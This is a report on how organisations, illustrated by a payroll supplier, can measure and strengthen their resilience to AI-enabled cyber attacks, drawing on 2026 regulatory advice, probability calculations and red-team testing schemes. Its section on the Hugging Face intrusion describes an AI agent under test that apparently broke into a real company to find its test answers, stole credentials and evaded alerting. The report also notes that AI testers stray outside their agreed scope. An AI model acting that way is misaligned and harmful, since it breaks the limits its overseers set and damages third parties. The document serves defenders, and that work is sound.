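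| Limiting privileges | Taking over the first machine and moving on from it | The upload program can save files but can't install software | A second flaw may give the intruder more rights |
| Dividing the network | Movement to other machines | The payroll server can't contact the computers that support staff use | Some traffic has to pass, such as payment files |
| Restricting outbound traffic | Remote control and theft of data | The server can send data only to the bank and a few other addresses | An intruder can hide data in permitted traffic |
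| Logging | Every stage after entry, if somebody responds | An alarm sounds when the server starts scanning its neighbours | Logs alone stop nothing |
| Offline backups | The final damage | Staff can restore the payroll after an attacker encrypts it | They don't bring back stolen data |
| Memory-safe languages | Finding flaws and building exploits | No effect on the upload flaw | They rule out only some kinds of mistake |

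A phishing-resistant login uses a key stored on the employee's phone or on a small USB device. The key's response to each login request is tied to the website's address, so a response collected by a fake site doesn't work on the real one. An attacker can still get in by taking over the session of an employee who has already logged in.

Limits on outbound traffic work because exploits often make a server download more tools or connect back to the attacker, and a payroll server has little reason to contact unfamiliar addresses. An AI model directing the intrusion from the attacker's own computers also has to receive the result of each command. In this case, however, the attacker could pass commands and results through the upload page itself, which has to accept and answer outside requests.

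Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, which removes a class of flaws without anyone having to find each one. They wouldn't help with the upload page, where the mistake is in the program's rules about which files to run. According to CyberMaterial's *AI accelerates vulnerability discovery*, Britain's NCSC wants software makers to adopt these languages along with containment technologies, which limit what an intruder can do from inside a compromised program. The payroll supplier can prefer products built this way, but it can't rewrite the ones it already uses.

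Dividing a network probably still slows an AI-enabled attacker, but AISI hasn't measured by how much, and a supplier shouldn't count on it to stop the strongest models. In April 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, found AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview somewhat reassuring. The model had often got stuck and needed human guidance on divided or more complex networks, especially those that separated office computers from industrial equipment. But a newer version of the model later finished AISI's industrial range, and in the Zero Energy test OpenAI's Astra models took over the separate research network, which nobody was defending.

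### Five steps to the salary file

Suppose the attacker has to complete five steps: exploit the upload page, become an administrator of the server, reach the machine that stores the salary file, open the file and send it out. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The supplier then divides its network, which it can do without knowing about the flaw. If this cuts the chance of reaching the storage machine to 20%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.2).

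The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly the benefit can disappear:

| Situation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| No special control | 59% |
| One control cuts one step to 20% | 13% |
| Same control, three tries at that step | 32% |
| Same control, ten tries at that step | 59% |
| Two controls, each cutting a different step to 20% | 3% |
| Same two controls, with a 10% chance that one weakness disables both | 9% |

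With ten tries, the attacker gets past the difficult step 89% of the time, and the overall chance of success returns to its original level. An AI model makes those extra tries easy, and ASD expects attackers' capability to depend increasingly on how much computing and time they have.

The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is true only for some controls. An attacker who needs to fool an employee gets another chance with each employee. But a firewall rule is either right or wrong, so repeating the same attempt gains nothing. In that case, the 20% describes the supplier's uncertainty about its own network, and a containment test like the one in the bank's evidence request could resolve most of that uncertainty.

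Two controls reduce the attacker's chance of success to 3% only if they fail for unrelated reasons. They may share a weakness, such as one administrator account that can change both the firewall rules and the file permissions. If the attacker has a 10% chance of getting that account and using it to undo both controls, the overall chance of success is almost three times as high. Adding more controls under the same account can't bring it below about 6%, because an attacker with the account can undo them all.

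Logging helps by limiting the number of tries. Suppose each failed try at the 20% step has a 50% chance of getting the attacker shut out. An attacker who keeps trying until shut out then gets past that step a third of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 22% of the time. Without alarms, an attacker with unlimited tries would succeed 66% of the time. This benefit depends on a person or program acting on the alarm before the next try.

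### What the agencies advise

Most official advice in 2026 consists of measures that security teams have heard about for years. In a joint statement on 22 June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) ask leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. They say these actions are "not new, but are now urgent".

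ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), sent to Australian financial firms on 8 May, likewise says its expectations aren't new. But this letter has some legal force behind it. ASIC cites its case against FIIG Securities, a bond broker that had to pay $2.5 million over security failures, for the principle that a firm must manage cyber risk in a way that is demonstrably effective and proportionate to its business. ASIC also tells boards to seek reports on whether controls work from end to end, "not just activity". For example, a payroll supplier that told its board only how many patches it had installed would be reporting activity.

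The UK's advice starts from the same basics. In Computer Weekly, NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse recommends that larger organisations get assurance that their commercial and open-source suppliers are ready for the wave of patches. NCSC also points organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic controls, and points operators of essential services to its more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework.

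The clearest departures from older habits are in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published on 6 July for government, critical infrastructure and large companies:

| Subject | Long-standing advice | What ASD asks for now |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Keep unnecessary systems off the internet | Identify every internet-facing service daily |
| Patching | Fix the most severe flaws first | Quickly fix or mitigate flaws of all severities in internet-facing services, automatically where a bad patch carries little risk |
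| Outages | Avoid them | Have the board accept brief ones caused by faster patching |
| Logs | Collect and review them | Let software respond with actions that are pre-approved, narrow and reversible |
| Incident plans | Write and rehearse them | Also test how quickly the organisation can block traffic and reset every password |

Because attackers can chain minor flaws together, ASD's advice on severity goes further than CISA's new deadlines for US agencies, which allow 60 days for some flaws on exposed machines. Following ASD's advice would mean more fixes for a team that may already have a backlog, so the payroll supplier could follow it only if it first exposed fewer services or automated much of the patching.

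Following the advice on outages means deciding how much downtime to accept, which an IT team usually can't do alone. If staff get blamed for every interruption but rarely for a patch that waited a week, they will delay patches. The board can remove that incentive by agreeing to, say, an hour's outage a month. The payroll company could tell customers in advance that the upload page may close without notice, except in the two days before payday.

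Automatic responses also need to be agreed in advance. If the payroll server starts scanning the supplier's network at 3 a.m., a program could cut the server's connection to the bank and leave a person to restore it in the morning. This fits ASD's three conditions, because the supplier and the bank can approve it beforehand, it affects only one connection, and anyone can reverse it. Letting a program delete accounts or rebuild servers would be much riskier, since an attacker might trigger a false alarm on purpose.

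In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published questions for boards to put to management. They suggest asking whether the organisation is delaying repairs because it thinks a weakness has low exposure or severity, and whether it could still detect and respond to attacks if they took hours instead of days. The guidance also recommends phishing-resistant login and extends the old rule of minimum privileges to AI agents, which a company could easily overlook when reviewing employees' accounts.

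### Are the fundamentals enough?

Officials agree on most of the controls but disagree about whether carrying them out faster is enough. On 30 April, APRA called for a "step-change" in managing AI-related risks. Eight days later, ASIC used the same phrase to describe AI models' capabilities, but told firms not to reinvent their approach.

The position of Australia's Department of Home Affairs is closer to ASIC's. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told government bodies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected and should implement ASD's existing recommendations. ASD had written in April that the age of AI "will require more than getting the fundamentals right" and that organisations need to consider using AI to protect their systems. The two positions are compatible if an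 older or cheaper model is good enough for defence, but they imply different priorities for an agency with a limited budget.

The best evidence for concentrating on basic measures is how attackers get in. In the UK government's *Open letter to business leaders*, ministers write that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. They add that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident, though this may partly be because companies that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with. Evidence about AI supports the same conclusion. NCSC has observed that AI-assisted attackers have mostly used old weaknesses since September, and ASD reports that Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in a single release. That was many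 times more than earlier AI-assisted searches had found, but none was a new kind of flaw.

In Verizon's latest breach data, 69% of breaches began with something other than an exploited flaw, and better login security would stop many of these. But exploited flaws had become the most common single way in even before the strongest AI models of 2026 appeared. The data covers only how intruders got in, so it can't be used to tell whether ordinary controls would have stopped them once inside.

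People who see a step change in AI-enabled attacks rely more on speed and laboratory results. The Astra models succeeded against Zero Energy even though it had many basic security measures in place. This shows that an attack can succeed against a network with many controls when nobody responds. Zero Energy also had gaps, such as missing patches, so the test doesn't show that basic measures fail when they are well run.

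Suppose an attack on the payroll supplier begins at 6 p.m. and takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy. It would end at 9.24 the next morning. If staff start reading alerts at 9, they have 24 minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. The supplier has the right control, but it is nearly useless when staff respond this late. To respond faster, a bank can hire people to watch overnight, but a small payroll company would probably have to pay an outside service or let software cut connections without human approval.

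The UK is planning to automate much more of its cyber defence. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with NCSC on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Futurescot describes a joint initiative by NCSC and the technology ministry to use frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks across the country. These are mostly plans. There is much better evidence that AI finds flaws for defenders, as it did for Mozilla, than that it can stop an intruder on a live network. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* that the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use such tools, but warns of growing pressure on organisations' defences in the meantime.

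The payroll supplier should put basic measures first, because an AI system monitoring a poorly segmented network will mostly report problems the supplier could have prevented. But even done well, these measures won't be enough if the supplier's plan depends on a person noticing something within an hour at night.

### NHS England makes its code private

Organisations can also try to make unknown flaws harder to find by hiding their source code. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had long published much of its software so that others could check and reuse it. On 29 April 2026 it told staff to make all repositories private by default from 11 May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the internal guidance, which allows exceptions only for an "explicit and exceptional need" approved by the Engineering Board. The guidance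 gives Mythos as an example of AI models that can read large amounts of code and draw conclusions from it. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary.

Researchers with access to Mythos warned NHS England about flaws in open-source software used across the health service, according to a Health Service Journal report relayed by Patient Safety Learning. One of the researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

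There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The government's guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, acknowledges that source code can make an attacker's analysis faster and more targeted, and that AI may increase this advantage. An attacker with the code can also practise on a private copy of the service and so make fewer attempts on the live one, where alarms can limit them. Saif Abed, a health security consultant quoted by Digital Health News, called the closure a sensible temporary step but wanted NHS England to follow it with a published threat assessment and a funded plan to reduce the threat.

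Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, argues against closing the public repositories in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026). Eden writes that other people have already copied all of the code, and that most of the repositories contain things like data sets, guidance and page designs that couldn't realistically cause a security incident. During the pandemic, NHSX published the code of its contact-tracing app as soon as the app was available, and Eden reports that this caused no security incidents.

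Secrecy has some value for new server code that nobody has copied. An attacker can take apart an app that people download, but outsiders have no copy of a program that runs only on an NHS server. They can still probe it from outside, but this is slower and easier to notice. Eden's claim that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source" software therefore goes too far.

Nesbitt-Smith's scan of British public bodies' code gives evidence both for and against keeping code public. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the planning body's access key had been in public view for 18 months. An attacker could have found it in that time, and a private repository would have kept it from outsiders. But the public code also let an independent researcher find the key and report it. Even if the body then made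 the repository private, only cancelling the key would stop someone who had already copied it from using it.

The government guidance, published on 14 May, recommends keeping code open by default and warns that keeping it private can reduce the urgency of repairs. A team that wants an exception should write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would add and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception should be narrow, expire after a set time and need fresh approval to continue. This seems better than closing all code, because the exception would cover an unreleased fraud-detection program but not a page design. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for an open-source security foundation, notes that NHS England had published no threat model for its decision.

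The number of closed repositories is uncertain. In mid-May, OpenSSF found counts ranging from nearly 200, the figure given in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (Eden, 2026), to more than 850. The guidance had warned that closure can become a "one-way door", because a team that works in private finds it harder to publish safely later. On 23 November, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported no sign of a reversal. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code. By Näder's count, about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the beginning of September.

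## Can resilience be measured directly?

However many of these measures the payroll supplier adopts, the bank can't work out from a list of them how likely an attack is to succeed. Two suppliers might both keep logs, divide their networks and back up the payroll, yet one answers alarms within ten minutes and the other doesn't check them until Monday morning.

A direct measurement of resilience would state the probability of a specified loss, given a named attacker budget, starting position and defending team, on a given date. For example, the supplier might report that on Saturday 12 December 2026 an attacker with one proficient operator and $10,000 of AI use, who already controlled the payroll server and faced the usual weekend staff, had at most a 26% chance of redirecting a salary. Each part of that statement affects the number:

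| Part | In the example | Why the number depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A salary goes to the attacker's account | Copying the salary file may be much easier |
| Attacker budget | One proficient person and $10,000 | A result for $500 says little about $10,000 |
| Starting position | Control of the payroll server | An attacker on the outside still has to get in |
| Defending team | The usual weekend staff | The weekday team may respond hours sooner |
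| Date | 12 December 2026 | Models, software and staff all change |

The 26% applies only once an attacker controls the server, so it isn't a yearly risk. If the bank thought an attacker had a 10% chance of gaining that control in a year, the yearly chance of a redirected salary would be at most 2.6%. A test could produce the 26%, but the 10% would be a guess.

### A test that could produce the number

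The supplier first gives the testers a foothold, in this case control of the payroll server, so they don't have to find a zero-day. This fits supervisors' current advice. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB) to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks, recommends assuming that attackers will breach the outer defences.

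The red team then pursues a business goal, using AI agents and the budget that the bank expects attackers to have. For example, the testers might have to change the account number of a fictitious employee whom the supplier has added to the payroll. The defenders work their normal shifts and don't know about the test, but one manager does and can stop it at any time. Unlike AISI's ranges, this test has live defenders who can respond.

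An invented record of one run might look like this:

| Event | Clock | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Testers start on the payroll server | Saturday 01:00 | 0 |
| Software raises the first alert | Saturday 01:20 | 20 minutes |
| A person reads the alert | Saturday 08:50 | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| Staff cut the server off from the network | Saturday 09:40 | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Staff finish restoring the payroll on clean machines | Sunday 04:40 | 27 hours 40 minutes |

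The supplier should also record how far the testers got. Here they could read the salary file but didn't manage to change it. That is a clean run for the loss in question, but it would be more reassuring if they had got no further than the payroll server.

Detection took 20 minutes if it means that an alert was raised, or nearly eight hours if it means that a person read the alert. Suppliers will be tempted to report the shorter time. The bank should ask for both, because nobody acted on the intrusion during the seven and a half hours between them.

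### What CBEST and TIBER-EU already do

Financial regulators have run tests much like this for years. Britain's CBEST tests run on firms' live production systems, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU, the European framework for such tests, in early 2025 to match DORA's technical standards, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. In November 2025 the ECB adopted the framework for the significant banks it supervises, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow.

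"Threat-led" means the test starts from intelligence about who might attack the firm being tested. In a TIBER-EU test, an intelligence provider writes several threat scenarios, the red team turns them into attack plans, and the provider keeps supplying fresh intelligence while the test runs. The test could therefore cover an AI-enabled attacker without any change to the rules if the provider included one in its intelligence report.

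Regulators have not gone much further than that. In April 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was working to bring AI scenarios into cyber testing (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios of AI-enabled attacks for firms to use in their own tests. In July the governor described the Bank's work in almost the same words (Bailey 2026), so it was evidently unfinished. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, reported that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and its companion scheme STAR-FS in particular.

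In the letter, Buch treats DORA's existing requirements as still valid and suggests exercises with high-speed, high-volume attacks and break-ins through zero-day vulnerabilities, but doesn't mention threat-led tests. The law firm Linklaters observed in September that recent guidance from British and EU supervisors introduced no new rules, though it indicated what supervisors were likely to ask. It seems a bank could still satisfy either scheme with a red team that used no AI.

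The resilience standard may get tougher. CBEST aims to ensure that important firms can keep their services running through "severe but plausible" disruption, and Bailey wrote that AI raises the threshold for what counts as severe but plausible. Each firm and its supervisor are left to debate how much higher it is.

These schemes also give a firm a list of weaknesses and an agreed plan to fix them, rather than a probability. American Banker reports that firms in the 2025 round of CBEST tests often failed to maintain strong configuration practices, which is useful for them to know. The Bank of England describes the assurance from CBEST as "strong". CBEST may well provide strong evidence about the weaknesses that the testers found, but it provides weak evidence about how often an attack would fail, because each firm is tested only once every few years.

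### How many clean runs are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence limit is the highest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time:

highest p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest success rate per run that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
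| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 26% in the supplier's statement comes from ten clean runs. These figures are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, but the bank can't assume that it is.

If the success rate per try is at the 3% limit, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). This matches the limit's 95% confidence level because both calculations use the same equation. After any number of clean runs, it therefore remains plausible that an attacker with the same number of tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

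To bound the attacker's overall chance of success at 10%, the supplier would need about 28 clean runs for each attempt the attacker can make. Under the bank's threat model, attackers could afford 59 attempts from April 2027, so the supplier would need nearly 1,700 clean runs. These would cost about $282,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on AISI's range, and would take almost three years if done one after another at 15.4 hours each.

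It matters a great deal whether the runs are independent. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the network has a hole that every run would find, and that otherwise no run can succeed. The success rate is still 3% on average, but an attacker with 100 tries does no better than an attacker with one, and a single failed run would rule the hole out. Real networks are somewhere between this case and full independence. A hundred runs of the same model with the same instructions may repeat one line of attack a hundred times, so testers learn more by varying the models, instructions and starting points.

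### What a lockout does to the sum

On a live network, let d be the chance that defenders notice a failed try and shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The next table uses the same attacker as before, with a 3% chance per try and at most 100 tries.

| Chance that a failed try ends in a lockout | Attacker's overall chance of success |
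|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

Even a 10% chance of a lockout cuts the attacker's overall chance of success by about three-quarters. The supplier would struggle to match that by making each try harder, since it would have to cut p, the chance that a single try succeeds, from 3% to below 0.3%.

A small test is also far more informative when it includes live defenders. Suppose all ten runs fail and the staff shut the testers out every time. The 95% limits are then at most 26% for p, the chance that a try succeeds, and at least 74% for d, the chance that defenders shut the attacker out after a failed try. In the worst case within those limits, an attacker with unlimited tries succeeds 32% of the time. Confidence in that figure is only about 90% because it combines two 95% limits. Ten failed runs on an undefended copy could not rule out a 95% chance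 of success for an attacker with just ten tries.

The formula assumes that tries come one at a time and that a lockout lasts. If each try has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who launches 20 at once, before anybody answers the first alarm, has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Rich Mogull, speaking in a discussion held by the training organisation SANS about the July attack on Hugging Face, called this swarming the one genuinely new behaviour in that incident. An attacker who holds a second stolen password can also come back after being locked out.

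### The Hugging Face intrusion

Bailey wrote on 9 July 2026 that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. Early that same morning, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills began attacking Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The company believes the agent was looking for the answers to its test. One success doesn't establish reliability, and people can dispute how well defended the target was, but it was a real company with a security team.

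A malicious dataset made one of Hugging Face's processing servers run the agent's code, much as the special file does on the payroll supplier's upload page. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. METR later found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

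*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but together they opened a path. Repeated attempts are likely to succeed eventually, even if each one has only a small chance. If each action had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of opening a way in, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of 17,600 would do so. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to stop an attack. If each action had carried even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a lockout, the agents would have lasted about 1,000 actions on average.

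Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that, over several days, the defences blocked many attempts to make Hugging Face's servers send requests on the agent's behalf, but nobody followed these up. Kaspersky, which sells security products, notes that monitoring systems often file blocked events as information that needs no response. Hugging Face also used a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of several signals eventually flagged the break-in, but that alert did not get people's attention promptly either.

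The plainest explanation comes from SANS, which reports that the alerts came in at the wrong severity over a weekend and the system paged nobody on call. The SANS page doesn't name the victim, but it is about this case. It draws on the defenders' debrief about an autonomous attack in July 2026, and another SANS article describes the same four-day intrusion and names Hugging Face. Evron reports the same fault in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, after hosting the company's team at a meeting of several hundred security leaders.

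The severity rules suited a human intruder, who tends to follow one or two routes and eventually does something alarming. The agents tried many routes at once, and each probe fell below the threshold for waking somebody. The agents were also hard to distinguish from Hugging Face's own automation. SANS argues that a company needs a record of what its legitimate programs normally do before it can spot an intruder's programs.

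SANS and Kaspersky differ on how fast the agent moved. SANS describes three days of quiet probing before one path worked on the fourth, while Kaspersky reports that the agent gained administrator rights within 13 hours. Both could be right if Kaspersky counts from the first foothold. The difference is large enough to matter to a supplier that wants to copy these numbers into its threat model, and it shows why a test record needs a defined starting point.

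Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let the dataset run code, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its servers. It also changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. That helps only if the software rates a signal from the next attack as high-severity. The company says it also improved detection, and a test with many weak signals would show whether it improved enough.

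The team responded quickly after discovering the attack, but it ran into a problem that few incident plans cover. The safeguards on hosted AI models blocked analysis of the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because the agents had left test code that looked like an intruder's hidden tools. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the mass replacement of credentials among the steps that worked. A supplier's own exercise should therefore include and time these tasks.

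The damage was small. The agents read five datasets that seemed connected to the test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had accessed other customers' content apart from some operational records of searches. But this is weak evidence of how well the defences would have limited what a criminal could steal. Forlini reports that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation noticed that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action, a precaution that a ransomware gang with the same access wouldn't have taken.

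Evron estimates the attacker's costs at about $100,000, ten times the budget in the bank's threat model. That is somewhat reassuring for the payroll supplier, but it won't be for long if the price of running models keeps falling.

Decoys might have caught the agents earlier, and the Hugging Face team said it should have had some. A decoy is a fake password, server or file that no employee has any reason to use, so any use of it warrants an urgent alert. A careful human intruder may avoid decoys, but an agent that tries everything probably won't. If 3 of the 20 passwords stored on the payroll server are decoys, an intruder who tries ten at random has an 89% chance of using at least one decoy. Few cheap measures raise d as much, though a better model may learn to recognise poor decoys.

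### What APRA and ASIC count as evidence

APRA and ASIC held their nine roundtables while Hugging Face was dealing with the intrusion, and asked firms from large banks to mortgage brokers how they were preparing for AI-enabled attacks. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), their report on those meetings, lists evidence of preparedness in four areas. The right-hand column below was added here, and gives a number that a direct test could produce for each.

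| Area | Evidence on the regulators' list | A number to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and decisions | Clear authority, tested escalation, crisis exercises, and signs that AI has changed governance, risk appetite or spending | Minutes from an alert to a decision by someone who may shut the service down |
| Cyber fundamentals | Tested backup and recovery, strong identity controls, effective monitoring, timely repair of vulnerabilities | Hours to detect, contain and restore |
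| Critical dependencies | Maps of providers, assessments of concentration, tested fallbacks, clear accountability | Hours to move the payroll to the fallback |
| Collective resilience | Part in information-sharing forums, joint exercises, sector playbooks and coordinated assurance | Hours until other firms receive a useful warning |

Most of this evidence comes from doing something, such as restoring a backup, so it is much stronger than a policy document. The regulators also offer a good test for boards. If directors would be debating a key decision for the first time during an incident, they should treat that as a priority gap. Hugging Face lacked a rule about whom to wake, which is the kind of question a board can easily settle in advance.

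The list gives no attacker budget, starting position or pass mark. Two firms could both show "tested escalation pathways" even if escalation takes six minutes at one and six hours at the other. Leaving these details out may be sensible in a document for both banks and brokers, since a single pass mark would suit few of them, but each firm then has to choose its own numbers and justify them.

Participants were interested in AI for defence but agreed that little of it is yet governed, measurable and ready to use at scale. A firm that buys such a tool could run the same test with the tool on and again with it off, and compare the times.

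### Results expire, and other difficulties

A measured probability is out of date as soon as attackers get a better model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites evidence that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. If the red team uses the best closed model, its result should stay informative for roughly that long about attackers who depend on open-weight models. If it uses an open-weight model, the next release may make the result out of date within weeks.

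DORA's three-year interval between tests looks very long by comparison. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held for three years, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold. It would be unwise to assume the trend will last that long, but even a small part of that growth would make a clean test result out of date.

How far the attack got depends on the AI model used, so that part of the result goes out of date first. The time it takes to wake an employee doesn't depend on the model, and changes when the supplier alters its rota or alarms. The supplier could therefore repeat the attack on a private copy of its network whenever a much stronger model appears, and keep using the response times from the last live exercise. The testers would need the model's developer to grant them access for this work, because the ordinary safeguards would probably block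 it.

Teams also learn to pass the test. If the testers always start on the payroll server and try to change an account number, the staff can add an alarm for exactly that and score better without being much safer. Defenders who have seen nine runs in a month will also recognise the tenth. The bank can reduce both problems by choosing the starting point and goal itself, keeping them secret and spreading the runs over the year. But spreading them out conflicts with the need for many runs before the result goes out of date. The bank can't fully resolve this conflict, because a supplier might manage ten live runs in six months but not a hundred.

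Tests on live systems can do harm, such as stopping the payroll the day before payday. Testing a private copy of the system avoids this but leaves out the defenders, whose response is half of what the test should measure. The supplier can limit the harm from a live test by using a fictitious employee, scheduling the test well away from payday and having the testers simulate any destructive step. AI testers also sometimes act outside their agreed scope, so someone who can stop them has to watch throughout.

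A good result can also mislead because whoever sets the test's goal decides which loss it measures. For example, a supplier that tests only whether attackers can redirect salaries hasn't measured the risk of someone stealing the salary file. The bank should name the loss it fears most before it sees any results.

### What a smaller organisation can measure

A payroll company with a few IT staff can't run ten red-team exercises in six months. The Bank of England says smaller firms often have fewer resources and less expertise, and sees a stronger case for shared tools and defences. Weaknesses at these firms also put others at risk. Commissioner Simone Constant calls the financial system "only as resilient as its weakest link" in ASIC's announcement of the roundtable findings.

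Small companies can instead time the parts of their response separately. SANS has turned the Hugging Face debrief into nine questions, most of which have an answer that a company can put a clock on. SANS sells the training that it recommends alongside them, but the questions cost nothing to use. Several of them convert easily into drills for the payroll supplier:

| Drill | What the supplier times |
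|---|---|
| Set off a harmless high-severity alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | Minutes until a person responds |
| Pick an account that a program uses, at random | How long staff take to list what it can reach and what it did in the past 90 days |
| Replace every password and access key, including those that programs use | Hours until everything works again |
| Act as though the usual AI provider has refused to analyse the attack | Hours until another model is doing the work |

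For the last of these, SANS advises small teams against buying their own hardware. They can arrange access to a suitable model from a provider in advance, so they don't have to negotiate a contract during an attack. The two published British scenarios of AI-enabled attacks could serve as the script for a discussion exercise with the directors.

Simple drills have a statistical advantage over an elaborate exercise because the supplier can repeat them. If staff answer all 30 alarms in a series of drills within 15 minutes, the true rate of answering on time is very probably at least 90%, by the same formula as before. Thirty alarms a year is about one every twelve days. They have to fall at random hours, since a perfect record on weekday afternoons is no evidence about Saturday night.

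Companies that share a supplier could also pool their money for one full exercise. The roundtable report notes that firms in Australia can apply to the competition regulator for an exemption if they need to exchange commercially sensitive information to run a joint exercise.

A drill that starts with a serious alert would have missed the fault at Hugging Face, which was in how the software rated a long series of minor alerts. The supplier can also test for that by having a member of staff make a few hundred failed logins and blocked requests from several machines over a weekend, none of them serious enough to page anyone on its own. The staff member records when someone is paged, if anyone is.
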